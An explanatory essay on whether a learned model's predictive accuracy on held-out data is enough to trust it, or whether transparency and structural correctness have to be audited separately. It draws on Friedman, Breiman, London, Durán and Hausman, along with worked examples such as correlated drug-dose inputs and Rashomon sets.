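# Predictive accuracy as a test of learned models, and the case for auditing transparency and structure separately

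## What does a test of predictive accuracy measure, and what does it leave out?

A learned model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from examples instead of from a programmer. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, meteorologists use them to forecast the weather, and biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins. People usually judge a learned model by its predictive accuracy, meaning how closely its outputs match outcomes not used in its training, for a stated kind of data and measure of error. They can also ask whether users can follow how the model arrives at an output, and whether its internal steps correspond to causes in the world. Researchers disagree about whether a high accuracy score makes it unnecessary to check these other properties, and about how to check them if it does not.

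Scoring models on unseen data goes back at least to 1959, when Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how it became the norm in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had spent decades funding grand promises about artificial intelligence and had no good way to tell whether anything was improving. It began to publish data for narrow, concrete problems and to score every entrant on examples it had held back.

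### Training and scoring a model

Suppose a developer has n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with an outcome yᵢ, and wants a function f whose output f(xᵢ) comes close to yᵢ. A loss function puts a number on each miss. For numerical outcomes a common choice is the squared difference, and its average over the examples is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Training adjusts the numbers inside f, its parameters, until the loss on the examples is low. Low training loss alone is weak evidence that f will predict well on new examples. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a polynomial with enough terms, which will pass exactly through every training point as long as no two points share an input, but may still be useless between them. Fitting the training examples more closely than the population they came from is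 called overfitting.

To test predictive accuracy, a developer holds some examples back from training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The developer fits the model on the training data, freezes it, and computes its average loss on the test data, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the empirical error. The developer wants to know the expected error, the average loss over an endless supply of new cases from the same population. Because the frozen model does not depend on the test cases, the empirical error estimates the expected error just as any sample average estimates a population average. If a classifier would be right on 90% of all cases, its score on 1,000 independent test cases will fall within two percentage points of 90% about 95 times in 100.

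Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out three conditions that the inference needs. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from one fixed distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there must be enough of them. The first condition is the easiest to break by accident. A developer who tries forty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test set to choose the model, so that score will tend to be too high. The usual precaution is to choose among versions with a separate validation set. When data are scarce, developers split the training data into K parts and train K times, validating on a different part each time (K-fold cross-validation). In practice, validation and test sets are not always kept separate. Dive into Deep Learning acknowledges that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies,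 because the experiments have no true test set.

Mean squared error comes in squared units of whatever the outcome is, which makes it awkward to compare across problems. R-squared rescales it by the spread of the outcomes, with ȳ as the average outcome:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The documentation page *r2_score* for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives the reference points for R². Perfect predictions score 1.0, and a model that ignores its inputs and always outputs the average scores 0.0. Scores can be arbitrarily low. For true values of 1, 2 and 3, the predictions 3, 2 and 1 score −3.0. Statisticians often say that a model with an R² of 0.9 "explains" 90% of the variance, where "explains" refers only to the size of the errors.

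How good a model appears can depend on the measure used. People often score a classifier by its share of right answers, while training usually minimises log-loss, a penalty based on the probability that the model assigned to the correct category. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, works through a case with two categories. Raising the probability of the correct category from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one but only lowers the loss from 0.71 to 0.67. A confident mistake, with a probability of 0.01 on the correct category, has a loss of 4.6. So a model can get more answers right while its loss rises, if it narrowly corrects some wrong answers but grows more confident in others. An average score can also hide uneven errors. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, warn that the error may be much higher for one class of cases than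 for the rest.

All of this assumes that the cases a model meets in use come from the same population as the test cases. If they don't (a distribution shift), the test score guarantees nothing without an assumption about how the two populations relate. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, trained to zero loss on adding three-digit binary numbers. Counting leading zeros, there are only 64 such sums, so a lookup table would be enough. A network that stores the table and a network that carries digits properly get the same score. Nothing in the training loss favours the network that carries, though only that network has any prospect of adding four-digit numbers.

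### The world, the model and the explanation

The two adding networks differ in how they get their answers. Describing that difference requires distinguishing three things: the process in the world that produces the outcomes, the model fitted to data from that process, and, often, an explanation of the model, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most to a particular output.

Predictive accuracy measures how closely a model's outputs match actual outcomes. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Structural correctness is how closely the model's internal relations match the causes or laws that produced the data.

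A model can predict held-out data well and have a faithful explanation, yet still have learned the wrong structure. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) gives a medical example from earlier work by DeGrave and colleagues. Neural networks trained to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays predicted well on held-out images. Heat maps of the influential regions highlighted some lung tissue, but also the edges of the image and the markers that distinguish left from right. The maps were faithful about the markers, since swapping them between an infected and an uninfected patient's images changed the networks' outputs much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. The networks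 lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a working definition, on which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the two and suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that convinces a judge but misreports a model for predicting reoffending. Faithfulness is also distinct from being right about the outcome. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguish "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy", since a system can reach a wrong decision and come with a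 correct account of how it got there. Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

The terminology is inconsistent. Jacovi and Goldberg list fidelity, descriptive accuracy, accountability and transparency among the words other researchers have used for roughly the same thing as faithfulness. Murdoch and colleagues want the output of an interpretation method to be "faithful to the underlying process", which concerns the world as well as the model. "Faithful structure" can therefore mean an explanation that gets the model's structure right, or a model that gets the world's structure right. Explanations of the X-ray networks fit the first description, but the networks themselves do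 not fit the second, so it is safer to use "faithfulness" for explanations and "structural correctness" for models.

Murdoch and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as the measure of how well a model approximates the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy (their name for faithfulness) as the measure of how well an explanation describes the model. On that view, a faithful explanation of an accurate model should be a fair guide to the world. Oh and Jin disagree, arguing that neither score is calculated from the world's structure, so no combination of the scores can show that an explanation matches it. They accept that accuracy may be enough for prediction, and object only when someone treats a description of the model as evidence about mechanism. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) gives this objection some support. It reports that, in experiments on data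 with a known origin, how well explanations matched the true data-generating process varied widely across pairings of dataset and model, even where average performance looked strong.

Transparency is the extent to which the people who must use, check or contest a model can see and follow how it reaches its outputs. It varies with the audience, since a full technical account may help an engineer but be useless to a loan applicant. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must list the level of accuracy separately in the instructions they supply. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems under the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's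 *Article 13*.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Developers can make a model's workings visible in two broad ways. The first is to restrict its form so that people can read it directly, which makes it interpretable by design. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* gives sparse linear regression and short rule lists as the standard examples. This restriction may make the model somewhat less accurate when the underlying relationship is complicated. The second is to train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to explain it. This post-hoc explanation doesn't change the model's predictions.

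Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for serious decisions, and that explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. A five-line rule list is both the model and its explanation, so the two cannot differ. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. For example, many researchers took attention weights, the numbers that govern how a language network combines the words of its input, as a direct view of the network's reasoning until later experiments cast doubt on that.

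### Three predictors with the same error

Even a model that anyone can read may have the wrong structure. Let x1 be the dose of a drug that a patient takes, x2 the dose written on the patient's chart, and y = 2·x1 the effect. The charts are accurate, so x2 equals x1 in all the training and test data, and the predictors 2·x1, 2·x2 and x1 + x2 are all correct on every available case. If someone then sets the chart entry to 0 while the patient takes a dose of 5, the true effect is still 10, but 2·x2 predicts 0 and x1 + x2 predicts 5.

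| Predictor | MSE when x2 = x1 | Prediction at x1 = 5, x2 = 0 | MSE for x1 = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with x2 = 0 | R² on those five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2·x2 | 0 | 0 | 44 | −4.5 |
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 5 | 11 | −0.375 |

Infinitely many other models do equally well, because a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 has zero test error for any value of a. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best. Something in the training procedure has to determine which model is chosen, and it may have nothing to do with pharmacology. Gradient descent, the standard method of repeated small corrections, gives both weights the same correction at every step because the two inputs are identical. If both weights start at zero, it ends at x1 + x2, with half the weight on a chart entry that has no effect on patients.

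More test data of the same kind will not show which of two features a model uses if those features always occur together. Oh and Jin make this argument for X-rays, supposing that patients' posture during imaging tracks the diagnosis in every population anyone can sample. A network that responds to posture and one that responds to disease then produce identical test records, however many patients the hospital adds. A sick patient who lies as healthy patients do would distinguish the two networks, but by assumption no such patient turns up. An investigator has to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that images everyone in the same position. Both approaches require knowledge about the world that the accuracy score does not supply. Even these tests cannot detect some differences between models. The formulas 2·x1 and x1 + x1 agree on every possible input, though one multiplies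 and the other adds.

Reading the formulas does not settle it either. All three are about as transparent as a model can be, and a reader can see that 2·x2 depends only on the chart. An explanation based on that fact is faithful to the model, but it would mislead a pharmacologist who took it as a finding about the drug. An explanation that attributed the output of 2·x2 to the dose taken would be correct about the drug but would misdescribe the model.

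Explanation methods differ in whether they reflect the model or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. The interventional version breaks the link between inputs before assigning credit, while the observational version keeps it. For a patient whose dose is 5 when the average is 3, the prediction is 4 above its average of 6. The interventional version credits x1 and x2 with 4 and 0 for the predictor 2·x1, with 0 and 4 for 2·x2, and with 2 and 2 for x1 + x2. The observational version gives 2 and 2 for all three. Its credits don't distinguish the models, but they identify both inputs as candidates for a follow-up experiment.

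Which version is more useful depends on the user's purpose. On real loan data, Chen and colleagues let hypothetical applicants change the features that each version ranked highest. Following the interventional ranking lowered the model's predicted risk of default far more, as expected, because changing an input that the model ignores doesn't affect its prediction. They then took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, which makes it more useful to a biologist, who has little interest in which of several correlated genes a particular model used.

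Others need neither. *Importance of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, gives film recommendations and the machine reading of addresses on envelopes as cases where good test performance may be enough, because mistakes do little harm or people have long experience with the systems. As long as the charts stay accurate, a hospital that only wants to forecast the drug's effect can use any of the three predictors without noticing which one it has. But the choice of predictor matters to a patient whose chart is wrong, and to anyone who hopes to change the effect by changing x2.

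## Why do some hold that accuracy is enough?

Some economists, statisticians and philosophers think that in much of science and policy, as in the hospital example, people only want a forecast, and that asking how a predictor works often distracts from asking how accurate it is.

### Judging a theory by its predictions

One influential version of the argument is older than machine learning. Critics of economics had complained that its theories rest on plainly false assumptions, such as that firms calculate exactly which output will bring the highest profit. The economist Milton Friedman replied in a 1953 essay that the purpose of a theory is to predict things not yet observed, so the only relevant test is to compare its predictions with experience. These predictions can be about the past. If a theory implies that something happened in 1906 and nobody has checked the records, checking them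 is a fair test. A held-out test set works the same way, since its outcomes already exist.

Friedman's main example is the formula for falling bodies, s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula assumes a vacuum, where air pressure is zero, but air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Whether 15 is close enough to zero depends on what is dropped and from what height. The formula works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather at the same air pressure. It is also less accurate for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air pressure there is much lower. Friedman therefore holds that checking the formula's predictions is the only way to test whether its assumption is realistic enough.

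He went further and said that important theories will usually have unrealistic assumptions, because a theory is valuable when it explains a lot with a little. For example, we can predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by assuming that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get. Leaves don't actually seek anything, but the assumption correctly implies that foliage is generally denser on the south side. Similarly, a good billiard player plays as if he had solved the equations of motion, and asking him whether he had would be a poor test of that hypothesis.

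Friedman considered a statement of where a theory works to be part of the theory, because a theory can predict well in one case and fail in another. He expected economists to get broadly correct results about a cigarette tax by treating tobacco companies as perfect competitors, but the same treatment wrongly predicted that the companies would produce less under wartime price controls, when they produced more. He also accepted that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of facts. He preferred the ordinary biological account of leaves, in which they grow where sunlight feeds them, to its rival because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests on many other phenomena. So he could prefer one theory to another with an equal score on the same kind of data, but only because it had passed more tests of prediction elsewhere.

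### Breiman's two cultures

Friedman was defending simple theories with false assumptions, but Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used much the same test to defend models too complicated for anyone to understand. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes, and divided statisticians into two cultures by how they treat it. The "data modeling" culture, which he put at 98% of the profession, assumes a form for the mechanism inside the box, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, then estimates the weights and draws conclusions from them. The "algorithmic modeling" culture, the other 2%, treats the mechanism as unknown, looks for any function that predicts outcomes from inputs, and judges it by its accuracy on held-out cases.

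Breiman objected that most statisticians draw conclusions about their model's mechanism, which may be a poor copy of nature's. The usual checks of fit seldom reveal this. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, both pass such checks, and reach different conclusions about the world. Accuracy on held-out cases at least gives a graded measure of how closely a model reproduces nature's outputs.

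Breiman had formed these views during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine. It had cheap measurements of the fragments each compound broke into, but too few chemists to interpret them. Breiman built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, from 25,000 compounds and tested it on another 5,000. It was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. He had drawn its 1,500 candidate questions from research into the traces that chlorine leaves, so he used knowledge of the mechanism to build the model, even though he did not consider mechanism when judging it.

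Breiman also claimed that an accurate model is a better source of information about the mechanism, even if nobody can read the model. Friedman's argument did not need this claim. Breiman's evidence includes records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard readable method, had an error rate of 17.4%, and its largest standardised weights were on variables 7 and 11. A random forest, which takes a vote among many randomly varied decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3%. To see which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. Logistic regression using only variables 7 and 11 had an error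 rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives.

A doctor who trusted the readable model's largest weights would therefore have looked at the wrong measurements. Breiman concluded that it is soundest to seek accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works. But the forest in his example showed only which variables were predictive, which is less than "information about the mechanism" suggests. Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and using both predicted no better than using one. The forest could not establish that changing either variable would save a patient, because a variable can predict an outcome without causing it. Breiman's theory also relied on the i.i.d. assumption, which can fail when a model is moved to a new hospital.

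### Decisions that need only a forecast

Many decisions do not require knowing what causes the outcome. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two people making decisions about rain. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds on his way to work and must decide whether to take an umbrella, so he only needs to know how likely rain is.

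They make the distinction with a derivative. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff, and its size depends on Y, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so that factor is zero and only the prediction matters. If the nuisance of carrying an umbrella is 1 and that of getting soaked is 5, carrying one is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, however the forecast was produced. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so the first term is zero and the dance's value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

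A model built for such forecasts may have internal numbers that mean very little. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a regression that estimates one weight as 1, give or take 0.001, and another as 4, give or take 10. Shrinking the second weight towards zero would improve the forecast, because using such a noisy estimate at full strength adds more error than it removes. Machine learning methods do this systematically by minimising the training error plus a penalty on complexity, and they set the size of the penalty by testing on held-out data. This improves predictions but deliberately biases the weights, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the weights come with few useful guarantees.

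Their main application is hip and knee replacement for older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it does little good for a patient who dies within the year. Kleinberg and colleagues took the records of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010. They used two-thirds of the records to fit a model with 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in that period. (The paper's text gives 56%, but only the lower figure fits its statement that this group accounts for a tenth of the futile operations.) They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients of middling risk would avoid 10,512 futile procedures a year and redirect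 $158 million, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived to benefit from it.

Using the forecast doesn't require knowing why these patients die, but it does require knowing that the surgery isn't what kills them. Otherwise the decision affects the outcome, and the problem is no longer one of pure prediction. The authors therefore left out deaths in the first month, which may result from the operation. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, using signs such as doctor visits for joint pain, and found no significant variation with predicted risk. Both steps rely on medical knowledge that the model's accuracy could not have supplied.

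Later work suggests that good forecasts can bring large gains. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In every case they found large benefits at no net cost to the government, which they called a "free lunch". They recommended more research and careful evaluation rather than immediate rollout.

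### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the case for accuracy in medicine, where the demand for explanations is especially strong. He traces that demand to the expectation that any expert can explain their work as a structural engineer can. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. London thinks this is the wrong standard for medicine, because doctors know far less about the causes in their field. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. When he wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain. Prescribing these drugs was justified by evidence that patients improved.

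Convincing but wrong explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. Doctors also treated late-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, based on a plausible theory of how the drugs worked, until trials refuted it. Researchers stopped one trial of vitamin supplements early because the people taking them had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never receive approval for any use, even though developers usually have a theory of why each should work.

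Rejecting an opaque model leaves patients dependent on doctors' judgement, which is also opaque. Doctors constantly judge how age, sex or other illnesses will alter a treatment's effect, and London describes these judgements as associations stored in a neural network inside the doctor's head. Colleagues cannot inspect that network, and equally qualified doctors might disagree. Developers can at least measure a program's error rate and reduce it.

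If a readable model is less accurate, patients suffer from its extra errors. Suppose a clinic screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a disease. A model that detects 95% of cases misses 50 people, and a more readable one that detects 90% misses 100. London calls a blanket preference for the simpler model "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit makes up for the extra 50 missed cases. This argument assumes that the readable model is less accurate, which Rudin disputes for many high-stakes uses. London adds that people may mistake the associations they see in a readable model for causes, and he interprets a well-known pneumonia model in light of that risk.

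London wants more than a good benchmark score before trusting a model. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics and look for conditions in which it fails. Before it is adopted, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals should keep checking it as practice changes.

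A trial of aspirin compares people who take it with people who do not, whereas a test-set score compares a model's outputs with existing records and changes no patient's treatment. Aspirin's history therefore supports trusting a model that has improved patients' health in a trial, whether or not anyone can explain how the model works. It gives a hospital much less support for trusting a model on a test-set score alone.

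### Reliability without looking inside

London's validation programme does not settle when a person is justified in believing an opaque model's output. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) answers with a theory he calls computational reliabilism, under which a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. For Durán, a reliable algorithm tends to produce true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record so far is not enough. He borrows from an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a trustworthy process, even if the believer cannot describe the process.

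Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Durán compares it to a microscope, which biologists trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what they report. He groups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

| Type of indicator | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, validation against independent data, handling of unfamiliar data, a history of successful use of the same methods |
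| Scientific practice | Experts' part in the design, use of accepted theories and concepts |
| Social assessment | Replication, further experiments, debate among specialists |

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It combined research papers and biomedical data in a network linking diseases, genes and drugs. After the proposal appeared, other doctors warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team accepted limits on where its recommendation applied. Durán counts this debate among the reasons to believe the output. He allows that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best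 diagnoses.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a separate argument against basing trust on transparency. They consider an opaque algorithm A that classifies skin cancers, and a second program P that explains A by relating its outputs to a mole's size, shape and colour. A doctor who looks at P's heat map or decision tree may feel that she understands A. But P might ignore variables that matter to A, and she needs some reason to think it does not. If the reason is a third program that explains P, the same doubt arises again. This is a serious difficulty for post-hoc explanations, but it has less force against a model that is interpretable by design, which needs no second program to explain it.

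Durán does not think that accuracy can replace transparency as the sole test. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal". About 1,120 photographs showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network's AUC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group a higher "criminal" score than a randomly chosen one from the other group. Guessing would give 0.5, so 0.954 is still very high.

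To check whether the network had merely memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, which shows that the original labels had some regular connection with the images. The control cannot identify that connection, because random labels break every link between label and image, including any that comes from how the photographs were taken. Wu and Zhang said they had dealt with lighting, angle and clothing, and announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

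Durán argues that the researchers had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of a face, however accurately the network sorted the photographs. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the project used no research on any of these. It had strong technical evidence but almost no scientific evidence. Durán calls such projects "just a bunch of data analysis" and says that they need support from a wider body of knowledge before anyone should believe their outputs. He therefore rejects both transparency as a requirement and predictive accuracy as a sufficient test.

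Durán's alternative is less exact than either, because he gives no rule for weighing the indicators, so two reviewers could examine the same system and disagree about whether it is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that people may add and rank indicators, and that nobody needs to "open" the algorithm. That last claim is easier to accept for error rates than for scientific practice. A reviewer must learn something about BenevolentAI's design to find out whether its developers built accepted biology into it, but need not trace how it reached a particular output. Durán and Jongsma also limit what reliability can justify. A doctor may have good reason to believe an output and still have to decide, with the patient, whether to act on it.

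### Looking under the hood

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, replied to Friedman in 1992 that even if a good used car is simply one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, driving it is not the only useful test. Hardly anyone would buy a used car on the basis of a road test alone, because the test samples only a small part of the car's future performance. A mechanic who looks under the hood can learn about the rest, for example from a worn brake line. Buyers would have no reason to look at the engine if they could observe all of the car's future journeys in advance.

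Hausman thinks that Friedman made the same mistake. Even if a theory's only purpose is to predict well, its past predictions may not be the only evidence of how well it will predict. Theories are useful mainly where nobody yet knows the answer, and examining their assumptions can help people judge those cases. Hausman accepts that some false assumptions do no harm, just as a broken air conditioner matters little in Alaska. He also grants that examining assumptions matters less as a theory's record of good performance grows. He thinks it is most useful when a theory fails or when somebody wants to apply it to something new.

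This reply needs some adjustment for learned models, because a large random test set is a much better sample than a drive around the block, as long as future cases come from the same population. It can still miss rare faults. If a model fails on one case in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random test cases will include no failures. Someone who can read the model might notice the faulty rule immediately. After a distribution shift, testing on the original test set may reveal nothing about the relevant failure, but anyone who reads the formula 2·x2 can see that it depends on the chart.

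The value of inspection depends, however, on what the inspector knows. A mechanic knows what a worn brake line does, but the surgeons who favoured radical mastectomy followed a mistaken theory of the disease for decades. London's examples therefore weaken Hausman's argument in fields where causal theories are poor, though they do not refute it. An inspector who suspects a fault can run the model on cases constructed to expose it, which puts patients at less risk than testing a theory by treating them. Friedman came close to accepting this when he said that asking businessmen about their motives could suggest new hypotheses but could hardly test old ones. Hausman's argument is stronger, because a sign that a model will fail on untested cases is evidence about its predictions.

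### Where the case is strongest

How much an inspection can add depends on how well the available tests cover the model's future use. They cover it best when next year's cases resemble last year's. People must also be able to observe and measure the outcome, as when a chemist checks whether a compound contains chlorine. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose using forecasts to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Part of the evidence for such forecasts is always missing, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The "criminal" label in the face study has a deeper problem, because it records what courts and police decided, not a property of the face.

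Fast feedback also helps, because a rain forecaster learns of a mistake the next day and can correct the model before it has misled many people. A hospital that predicts whether patients will die within a year must wait up to a year to discover that the forecasts have become less accurate, and will have made many decisions about surgery by then.

Finally, the accuracy view is safest when nobody acts on the inputs or the outcome in ways that change how the two are related. Another of Breiman's consulting projects shows how easily this condition can fail. In the 1970s he tried to forecast the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, training on five years of data and testing on two. The project failed because the model raised too many false alarms. Had it succeeded, a parent could have used the forecast to decide whether to keep a child indoors, which has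 no effect on ozone. City officials could have used it to tell government workers not to drive, but car exhaust was the main source of the ozone, and the model relied on traffic staying nearly the same from one weekday to the next. If enough drivers had stayed at home, the ozone might never have formed, and an accurate forecast would have been recorded as a false alarm.

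## How can equally accurate models differ, and does the difference matter in use?

Models with the same test score can give very different results when a hospital buys new cameras, a developer sells a model in a new country, or doctors change the treatment of patients whom a model marks as low-risk. A developer's choice among equally accurate models may not matter if the model is used only on cases like those in its test set and nobody acts on its inputs or outcomes.

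### How many models are nearly as good as the best?

Breiman borrowed the name "Rashomon" from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, for the many different models that can fit the same data about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) defines the set formally. Let F be a class of models, such as all linear formulas with ten inputs, and let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data. If f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

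{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }

where ε is the extra loss that the analyst is willing to accept. Using expected loss instead of training loss gives the "true" Rashomon set, which matters more for new cases but which an analyst can only estimate.

Correlated inputs make the set larger. In the drug example, the chart entry always equalled the dose, so the two were interchangeable. They remain nearly interchangeable if the charts contain a few errors. Rescale the dose x1 and the chart entry x2 so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, let ρ be their correlation, and let the effect be 2·x1 plus random noise with a variance of 1. The best predictor is 2·x1, with an expected squared error of 1. Moving an amount d of the weight to the chart gives (2 − d)·x1 + d·x2, which adds

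2d²(1 − ρ)

to the expected squared error. At a correlation of 0.99, the predictor 2·x2 ignores the dose completely and still has an error of only 1.08, so it is in the Rashomon set for ε = 0.1. If the inputs were uncorrelated, its error would be 9.

Noise in the outcomes makes small differences like this hard to detect. An analyst comparing 2·x1 with 2·x2 needs about 200 test cases for the expected gap of 0.08 to be twice its standard error. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise raises that number to about 800. *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising Rashomon sets, cites theoretical work showing that noisy data lead to large sets and that finite data inevitably leave several models indistinguishable by accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), which argues that large sets tend to contain simple models, adds that the effect may be weaker where there is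 little noise.

Irrelevant inputs have a different effect from noisy outcomes. In experiments in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), adding irrelevant inputs reduced the share of models in the class that were nearly as good as the best, as one would expect if most of the added models rely on useless information. Adding copies of useful inputs is likely to enlarge the set of nearly optimal models.

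Researchers can now list every member of the set for decision trees and for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. A bank that uses a decision tree could therefore check whether every good tree relies on an applicant's postcode or only some do. According to *VAR*, researchers can still only sample the set for neural networks.

### Ten models of house prices

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, showed how much the choice of model can depend on chance. They took 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey and predicted the logarithm of each home's value from 150 variables, such as its size and number of rooms. They used LASSO, a form of linear regression that minimises

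mean squared error + λ · Σ |bⱼ|

where the bⱼ are the weights on the variables. The penalty makes many of the weights exactly zero, so LASSO leaves those variables out of the formula. A larger λ leaves out more of them.

The two economists divided the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted LASSO to each. They used the same penalty strength, λ, each time, so that any differences would come from the samples. Each formula left out more than half of the variables, but the omitted variables differed between formulas, and few variables were consistently kept or dropped. R² was roughly the same for all ten.

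Equally accurate formulas can use different variables because some variables, such as floor area and number of rooms, carry much of the same information. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves a version of this for LASSO. When two inputs are equally good stand-ins for an unmeasured cause, LASSO tends to select either one with equal probability, and it adds other useful inputs before adding the second stand-in. This undermines the common check of refitting a model many times and counting how often each variable appears. Two interchangeable measures of size might each appear in half of the runs and so rank below a less useful variable that appears in most of them.

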